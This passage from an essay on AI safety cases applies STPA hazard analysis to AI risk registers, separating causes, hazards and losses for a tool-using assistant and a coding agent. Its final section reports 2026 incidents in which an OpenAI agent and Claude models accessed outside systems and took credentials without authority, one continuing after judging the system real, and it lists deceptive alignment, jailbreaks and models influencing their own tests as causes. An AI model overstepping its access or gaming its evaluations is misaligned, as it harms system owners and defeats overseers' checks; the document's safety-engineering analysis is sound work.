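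Gipiškis and colleagues defend lists of causes, but they say the key challenge in finding risk sources is to make sure that none has been overlooked, and that safety engineers can never be absolutely certain of this because people are fallible. They recommend experienced specialists and checklists to reduce the chance of missing something, and offer their own catalogue as an aid, while warning that it isn't exhaustive. A developer could cite the catalogue to show that it had looked carefully, but not to show that it had found everything.

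A list of causes can also miss hazards that arise when every part works correctly, as in the anti-skid example. Gipiškis and colleagues mention the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in the US stock market caused partly by interactions between trading algorithms that were each doing what their designers intended.

If the developer starts from hazards, the premises change:

1. The system does not enter any of the listed hazardous states, or does so rarely enough for the stated use.
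2. Every unacceptable loss that the system could lead to would have to come through one of those states.

The first premise no longer depends on the developer knowing every cause. Testers can try any method of getting weapon instructions out of the chatbot, and a success counts against the safety case even if they can't explain it. An unknown cause therefore has some chance of showing up in the evidence.

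The second premise is still about completeness, so the problem remains, but it is smaller because reviewers can check a short list of hazards against the losses.

Even a short list is hard to complete, though. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks in their collection covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and that none covered more than 20. Many of the frameworks weren't trying to cover everything, and the subdomains mix causes with hazards and losses. Still, people who classify AI risks often leave out large areas of the subject, and people who write hazard lists probably do too.

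Slattery and colleagues also suggest using their taxonomies to structure safety cases. The Domain Taxonomy could help a developer check whether it has forgotten a kind of loss, but it would be a poor outline for the safety case's argument. A developer that wrote a branch for each subdomain would have one about "lack of transparency or interpretability" and another about "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Completing the transparency branch wouldn't show that the developer had avoided any dangerous state, since people can use a transparent model for fraud.

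### What an argument from hazards still cannot show

The main weakness of an argument from hazards is that its evidence comes from particular tests. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get weapon instructions and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 0.1%. (If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 0.05.) A service that received a million similar requests a year could still answer up to a thousand of them. The calculation also doesn't apply to requests of a different kind.

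Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe leak tests that show how much the kind of request matters. They used published results for an early version of GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. The test put email addresses into the model's context and measured how often the model revealed them.

| What the model saw first | Share of trials in which it revealed the address |
|---|---|
| No example | 0% |
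| One example of a model revealing such data | 51% |
| Three examples | 84% |

A developer that had run only the first test could have truthfully reported that the hazardous state never occurred. These are benchmark results from an old model, not observations of a live product, so they don't describe current systems. But the pattern would be a problem for any safety case, because a state that is absent under one set of conditions may be common under another, and testers can't try the second set until they think of it.

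Causes therefore return to the argument as conditions to test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list four mechanisms for leaks of sensitive information and have written tests for two. One untested mechanism is contamination between customers, in which one customer's data reaches another. They rightly leave it on the list as a visible gap. A safety case would start with the claim "the assistant does not reveal personal data to people who have no right to it" and list the mechanisms below it as reasons to run particular tests. A reader could then see which parts of the claim had no evidence.

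The evidence also has to come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving. This describes the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly, such as motorways in dry weather. Developers can look for hazards within those conditions and work out how the system could leave them. Khlaaf argues that nobody has defined such conditions for general-purpose models, and that without them the models have too many possible applications for their risks to be tractable to evaluate. If so, a developer can make a much stronger safety case for a hospital's appointment assistant than for the model inside it.

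Attackers also make past evidence less reliable. Unlike a brake, a chatbot faces opponents who study its test results, and someone may find a new disguise the week after testing ends. Continuous screening helps as long as the screening program detects the instructions. If it misses them, the company's records will show no hazardous states even when they occur, and the safety case will look stronger than it is.

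### Whether typing changes results

The case for sorting entries by type rests mostly on arguments and arithmetic. Some experimental evidence exists on whole methods of hazard analysis, and it is relevant because STPA separates losses, hazards and causes more strictly than competing methods do.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. In a fault tree, analysts start with one unwanted event and work down through the combinations of events that could produce it. The experiment randomly assigned 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. They used written instructions and paper templates to apply the methods to the software in a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system.

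Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured effectiveness by how many distinct software safety requirements the students identified, and efficiency by how long they took. Both differed significantly between the methods. STPA produced more distinct requirements than either of the others, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy the students found them to use and understand.

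These results are encouraging for STPA, but they are weak evidence about typing. The experiment was small, its participants were students, and a larger set of requirements isn't necessarily a better one. More importantly, the methods differ in many ways, and the students may have found more with STPA because of its model of who controls what or its search for unsafe control actions. Fault tree analysis also separates the unwanted event at the top from the causes below it, which suggests that most of STPA's advantage came from something other than this separation.

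Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and others compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended safety assessment process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the industry process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson developed STPA, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The other experiments that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner review compare different kinds of fault tree.

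None of these studies involved an AI risk register, and none compared typed rows with mixed ones. It is also unclear how consistently people would sort the rows. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can reliably place new risks in their categories, and those categories are probably easier to apply than the distinction between a hazard and a cause.

The lack of evidence is consistent with the conclusion of Gipiškis and colleagues that there is no obvious best way to organise a long list of risk sources, and that its completeness matters more than its organisation. A team with little time might well do better to look for missing dangers than to sort the ones it has. The best argument for sorting is that it can help people find what is missing, since a team that starts from the hazard is less likely to stop at the first cause it thinks of.

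Researchers could test this reply with a small experiment. They could give several teams the same description of an AI product, with a second path to one of the hazards hidden in it, and give half of the teams a mixed register and the other half a typed one. They would then count how many teams in each half found the second path.

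## A mixed AI register rewritten as a typed list

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions and uses tools to read and send its users' email, edit their files and fill in web forms. The company trained the model itself, keeps the weights private and sells access to anyone with an email address. Its risk register has a single column headed "hazard" with ten entries: jailbreak, prompt injection, hallucination, biased training data, bioweapon attack, CBRN knowledge, user overreliance, data breach, deceptive alignment and reputational damage.

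The system boundary surrounds the model, its safeguards, the tools and their permissions, the stored data and the staff who run the service. Users, attackers and other people's computers are outside it, because the company can influence but not control them.

### The type of each entry

| Entry | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Cause | An attack by a user |
| Prompt injection | Cause | An attack, or a stray instruction in something the assistant reads |
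| Hallucination | Cause | A failure mode of the model |
| Biased training data | Cause | A flaw in the data |
| CBRN knowledge | Cause | Makes weapon help possible, but the model needs some of it to answer ordinary science questions |
| Deceptive alignment | Cause | A tendency of one component, in a service where the company can prevent later states |
| User overreliance | Splits: environment and cause | Users are outside the boundary, but the design of the answers is inside it |
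| Bioweapon attack | Splits: environment and loss | Someone outside releases the pathogen, and people die |
| Data breach | Splits: cause, hazard and loss | People use the phrase for all three |
| Reputational damage | Loss | Depends on what customers and journalists think |

"Data breach" needs splitting more than any other entry because it can mean a cause, a hazard or a loss. An intruder in the company's servers is a cause. The service is in a hazardous state if it sends Anna's tax return to a stranger. The loss is Anna's privacy, which she loses when the stranger reads the return.

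Leveson and Thomas list the leak of sensitive information as an example of a loss, so someone could object that the disclosure is a loss rather than a hazard. The disclosure can still be a hazard if the loss is that somebody reads or uses the data, because the tax return might go to an abandoned mailbox that nobody opens. A company that counts every disclosure as a loss needs an earlier hazard, such as "Assistant can open one customer's files while it works for another".

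"User overreliance" would be a cause for a hospital that ran the assistant for its own nurses, because the hospital trains and supervises them. This company doesn't train or supervise its users, so a user who follows a wrong dose without checking it is part of the worst-case environment. But the company decides whether the assistant shows its sources and uncertainty, so "answers hide the model's uncertainty" is a cause.

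The ten entries therefore contain one hazard, and only on one reading of "data breach".

### The losses

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI by applying it to three systems: a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an insulin pump that sets its own doses, and text-to-image tools for artists' storyboards. They sort losses into three kinds. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death and damage to property. Performance-related losses include time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses include patients' privacy and quality of life.

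For the assistant, a reasonable list of losses is:

1. Injury: people die or suffer injury.
2. Lost privacy: somebody reads or uses personal data without a right to it.
3. Lost property: people lose money, records or the use of their computers.
4. Unfair treatment: people lose jobs, loans or other opportunities because of their race, sex or disability.
5. Damage to the company: it loses reputation, customers or legal standing.

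The old register named or implied injury, lost privacy and damage to the company. It had no entry for unfair treatment, although that is the main reason to worry about biased training data. It also had none for lost property, a strange omission for an assistant that can edit files. Rismani and colleagues recommend four to six losses and no more than ten, so five is within the recommended range.

### Five hazards and their constraints

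The next step is to find states of the service that could lead to these losses. Each row below follows the handbook's pattern and ends with a constraint that inverts the condition.

| Short name | System and condition | Linked losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon help | Service gives an unvetted user substantial help with making or using a listed weapon | Injury, damage to the company | Unvetted users must get no more help with listed weapons than a search engine gives them |
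| Disclosure | Service discloses personal data to someone with no right to it | Lost privacy, injury, lost property, damage to the company | Service must disclose personal data only to people with a right to it |
| Unauthorised action | Service acts in an account or computer system without its owner's authority | Lost property, lost privacy, injury, damage to the company | Service must act only within the authority that the owner has given it |
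| Wrong advice | Service gives a user a wrong medicine dose, emergency instruction or legal deadline | Injury, lost property, damage to the company | Any dose, emergency instruction or legal deadline that the service gives must be correct |
| Unfair ranking | Service ranks people lower because of their race, sex or disability | Unfair treatment, damage to the company | Race, sex and disability must not lower anyone's place in a ranking |

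The list links disclosure to injury because the service might give a woman's new address to a violent former husband, and to lost property because a thief can use bank details. Treating "data breach" as only a privacy problem would miss both losses.

The old register listed CBRN knowledge and the bioweapon attack, but not weapon help, the state between them. It also lacked entries for unauthorised action, wrong advice and unfair ranking.

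The wrong-advice entry can be checked because it names three kinds of information, but it leaves out other dangerous answers, such as bad advice on mixing cleaning products. The company would have to add more kinds as it learned of them. The constraint also lets the service decline to answer, so the company should track how often it refuses people who urgently need help.

The company also has to decide whose approval counts as "owner's authority" before it can tell whether the assistant is in the hazardous state. A user may have permission to edit a shared folder, for example, without having the right to delete a colleague's work from it.

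Every hazard also needs a constraint that applies when prevention fails. If the assistant takes an unauthorised action, the company must detect it, stop the assistant and tell the owner. Carlucci and colleagues also describe an informal kind of constraint for recovering after a loss. Here it might require the company to restore any records the assistant deleted.

### Attaching the causes

The table lists each cause from the old register beside every hazard it can produce. For each hazard, it also adds one cause that the register omitted and an environment in which the hazard would lead to a loss.

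| Hazard | Causes from the register | A cause it omitted | Worst-case environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon help | Jailbreak, CBRN knowledge, deceptive alignment | Model learned to refuse only in English | User has a laboratory and wants to kill people |
| Disclosure | Jailbreak, prompt injection, hallucination, deceptive alignment | Software fault mixes up two users' sessions | Recipient is a violent former husband |
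| Unauthorised action | Jailbreak, prompt injection, hallucination, deceptive alignment | User gives a vague instruction | Owner has no backup |
| Wrong advice | Prompt injection, hallucination, biased training data, deceptive alignment | Official guidance has changed since training | User follows the answer without checking |
| Unfair ranking | Biased training data, deceptive alignment | User tells the assistant to mark down career breaks, which affects more women than men | Employer rejects the bottom half unread |

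The six causes appear 17 times. Some links are easy to miss when each cause has its own row. Hallucination, for example, can lead to a data leak as well as wrong advice, because an assistant that invents a colleague's email address could send the payroll file to a real stranger. Biased training data can also produce wrong advice, for instance if the model's information about a medicine comes mostly from studies of adult men and the user is a woman or a child.

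Deceptive alignment appears in every row, so it doesn't help tell the hazards apart. But it gives the company a reason to choose some controls that work however the model behaves, such as a limit on which folders the assistant can open.

A company that wants risk scores should score the five hazard rows, because scoring each cause separately counts the same danger several times. Causes still need owners, so the security team can keep jailbreaks and the data team can keep biased data. Each hazard also needs someone who checks whether the service is entering that state for any reason, including ones that neither team handles.

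The list will also go out of date. Rismani and colleagues found a type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace existing safeguards. For example, if an update makes the assistant much better at chemistry, the filter may no longer be good enough, even though the wording of the weapon help row stays the same.

The conversion above is not especially quick, but it should take less time than a full STPA analysis. For the image tools, *From Silos to Systems* reports that its lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA to each of the three stages she analysed, including steps that go well beyond sorting a list.

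### Eight hazards for a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues' June 2026 analysis of a company's internal coding agents lists six losses and eight hazards, which can be compared with the list here. The losses are of intellectual property, integrity regarding ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

The table paraphrases their hazards and classifies them with the questions used throughout.

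| Hazard on their list | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Agent has more technical permissions than its task requires | Hazard |
| Company integrates AI outputs without effective independent verification | Reads as a missing safeguard |
| Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person | Reads as a missing safeguard |
| Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | Reads as a missing safeguard, and "match" is vague |
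| Agent has a task outside the range that the company validated it for | Hazard, though the decision to assign the task is a cause |
| Agent works faster than the company can detect and intervene | Hazard |
| Model influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data by which the company judges it | Cause: it gives the company a false picture |
| Dependencies in the deployment prevent safe rollback or shutdown | Hazard with a cause attached |

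The entry about unverified outputs describes a missing safeguard, which is a step towards a hazard. An STPA hazard needs only a bad environment to become a loss. Unverified code does damage only if something is also wrong with it, and any such fault would come from the agent that wrote it, which is inside the system boundary. The hazard itself might be "Live systems run harmful code that nobody has found".

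Inverting the entry also gives a constraint that prescribes a solution, which Leveson and Thomas advise against at this stage. Carlucci and colleagues write that AI outputs must undergo effective independent verification before the company integrates them, but a company could also protect itself by keeping agent-written code away from any machine that holds customer data. The constraint also leaves out what "effective" verification has to find, which nobody can decide without naming the dangerous code.

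There is also a good case for treating code that enters the company's systems unchecked as a hazard. Two aircraft that violate minimum separation may both be in perfect condition. The hazard is the loss of a safety margin, and Carlucci and colleagues could say the same of unchecked code. A suitable worst-case environment also exists, because an outsider could plant instructions that lead the agent to write a security hole. The company can also see whether a check took place, whereas it can't monitor "harmful code that nobody has found".

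The comparison with aircraft is not quite right, because the distance between two aircraft determines how close they are to colliding, however they got there, whereas verification is only one way to keep harmful code out. But the point about monitoring is strong, because a hazard list full of states that nobody can detect would be of little use. The hazard "Live systems run agent-written code whose effects nobody at the company understands" keeps most of both advantages, since staff can check for it and are free to choose how to prevent it.

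The entry about speed needs a smaller fix. It compares the agent's velocity with the company's latency, but a speed can't be greater than a length of time. "Agent can complete a damaging change before anyone could stop it" means the same thing and gives testers something to measure.

The linked losses are less useful for ranking the hazards than they could be. Loss of reputation is linked to all eight hazards, and the first three hazards have identical links. Damage to the company likewise appears in every row of the assistant's list. A loss linked to every hazard can't help anyone decide which one to deal with first, so the ranking has to rest on the other losses.

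Carlucci and colleagues call their results one defensible application of the method, and write that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different hazard sets. They regard this as normal for qualitative safety methods, which make analysts' judgements open to audit without removing them. The same caveat applies to the five hazards above. Another analyst might merge disclosure with unauthorised action, or add "Company cannot stop the assistant's running tasks".

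As a partial remedy, Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts, deliberately diverse if possible, make separate lists and check them against one another. Comparing the lists will show two analysts that they disagree about whether a missing check is a hazard, but it won't help if they both forget the same loss.

### When "biased training data" is a hazard

Rismani and colleagues would classify some of the ten entries differently because they analyse each AI system in stages, each with its own boundary and hazards. For the sepsis warning system, which a Dutch hospital is developing, the stages are data collection, model building and use on the ward.

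| Stage | Number of hazards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | 5 | Training dataset is unbalanced; training dataset has wrong labels |
| Model development and evaluation | 5 | Model misses its performance requirements; team doesn't evaluate performance adequately |
| Clinical use | 3 | Physician misunderstands the output; physician diagnoses sepsis too late |

A flaw in the training data is therefore a hazard on the data team's list, and a physician's misunderstanding is a hazard on the ward's list. On the assistant's list, the nearest equivalent of the flaw is a cause, and the nearest equivalent of the misunderstanding is part of the environment.

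A data team can list a flaw in its dataset as a hazard for the same reason that engineers who design a car's communications bus can list a corrupted message as one. The data team controls the dataset but no later stage. Its worst-case environment includes developers who train on the data without checking it and physicians who trust the result. The assistant's data team could keep a similar list, with "Training data misrepresent a group of people whom the service will rank" as a hazard. The company would then copy that entry into the cause column beside unfair ranking.

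Merging the lists creates a problem because it produces a single list of 13 entries, with wrong labels in the same column as a late diagnosis. Typing is supposed to fix this kind of mixed register. Rismani and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping each hazard with its boundary and linking hazards in one stage to losses in another. A company that adopts their method has to preserve those links when it copies the entries into one register.

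Three of the five hazards for model development are also missing safeguards, in this case failures to adequately evaluate something such as performance or fairness. The list also includes a model that misses its performance requirements, which the missing evaluation would reveal. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they had limited insight into what their models learn. This may explain why AI analysts list absent checks so often, since they can see that a check is missing even when they can't see the flaw it would have found.

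The paper's clearest hazards are those of the insulin pump, "larger dose than needed" and "smaller dose than needed". But the paper also lists them for the stage in which researchers train the dosing model in simulation. No patient receives a simulated dose, so the entries for that stage are causes of hazards in the finished pump.

One of the sepsis hazards, as printed, is a training dataset that does comply with privacy regulations. A "not" is evidently missing. The slip is trivial, but a team that inverted the entry to write a requirement would notice it, because the requirement would call for a dataset that violates privacy regulations.

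### Checking the list against two incidents

None of the three systems in *From Silos to Systems* is an AI agent, so the paper can't show whether "unauthorised action" is a useful entry. Two incidents that became public in 2026 are more helpful.

In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations during security tests (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests*, 2026).

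| Incident | Cause | Hazard | Environment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending | Agent read non-public files and created a small test file without authority | Portal held aggregated statistics, not patient records | No evidence of lost privacy; damage to OpenAI's standing with the government |
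| Anthropic models and three organisations | Test machines had live internet access by mistake; in most cases the models wrongly believed that they were still in a simulation | Models entered live systems and took credentials without authority | The systems held real data, and two organisations had not noticed | Confidentiality of several hundred rows of production data |

Both incidents fit the hazard "acts in an account or computer system without its owner's authority", which wasn't among the ten original entries. "Data breach" comes closest, but a team reading it on an assistant's register would probably think of the company's own customers. Jailbreak and prompt injection don't fit, because nothing in the reports suggests that an outsider attacked the models.

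The Medicare case shows why disclosure and unauthorised action should be separate. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. The agent was still in the hazardous state. If the portal had held patients' files, patients could have lost their privacy through the same access.

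For the three organisations, the line between hazard and loss is less clear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes a model that obtained credentials and reached production data in the most serious case. Holding someone's credentials is a dangerous state that lasts until the owner changes them. But the organisation may reasonably count the model opening its database as a loss, even if the database held no personal data.

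The incidents show that the system boundary in the assistant's list is too narrow, because it covers only a service for users. According to BOL News, the Medicare access happened during the training of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's cases occurred in tests run by an outside firm, Irregular. A company that applied the boundary literally would have no row for a model that did the same thing before release. The row should define the system as "any model that the company runs, including in training and testing".

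Irregular's role makes the boundary between the system and its environment harder to draw. Reuters reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test systems connected to the internet. Anthropic could have treated Irregular's machines as part of the environment, but according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations*, it is handling the repairs as if it were solely responsible. That is the better choice for a hazard list because Anthropic can decide what a partner must check before a test begins.

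The cause column also needs more than one explanation. Anthropic said it found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, which counts against listing deceptive alignment as the cause, though this is a company's account of its own models. A false belief about the environment explains most of what happened. But Help Net Security reports that in one case the model continued after concluding that it was probably in a real system. Another model stopped when it recognised a real system. A company therefore can't satisfy the constraint just by making sure its models know whether they are in a real system.

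The constraint for when prevention fails needs a deadline. The Medicare access took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, up to 54 days later, and emailed the government agency responsible on 10 September, another 29 days later. The earliest of Anthropic's three cases dates from April. Anthropic had found all three by 24 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and notified the organisations on 27 July. Without a deadline, both companies would technically have met the requirement "The company must find out and tell the owner", since both eventually did.

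The owners can't make up for a developer that is slow to detect unauthorised access, because they may not notice it either. Two of the three organisations knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the access. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. A better constraint would require the company to detect unauthorised access within a day and to reach someone who can act on the warning within another day.

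The list's match with the incidents is weak evidence that the list is good, because it was written with knowledge of them. Carlucci and colleagues' list is a slightly fairer test because it appeared before either company disclosed what had happened, although it concerns coding agents at work rather than models in training or tests. Their entry on excessive permissions fits the test machines, which had unintended internet access. Their six losses fit less well because all are losses to the developer. Harm to the Australian government and the three organisations would count only as damage to the developer's reputation or legal standing.
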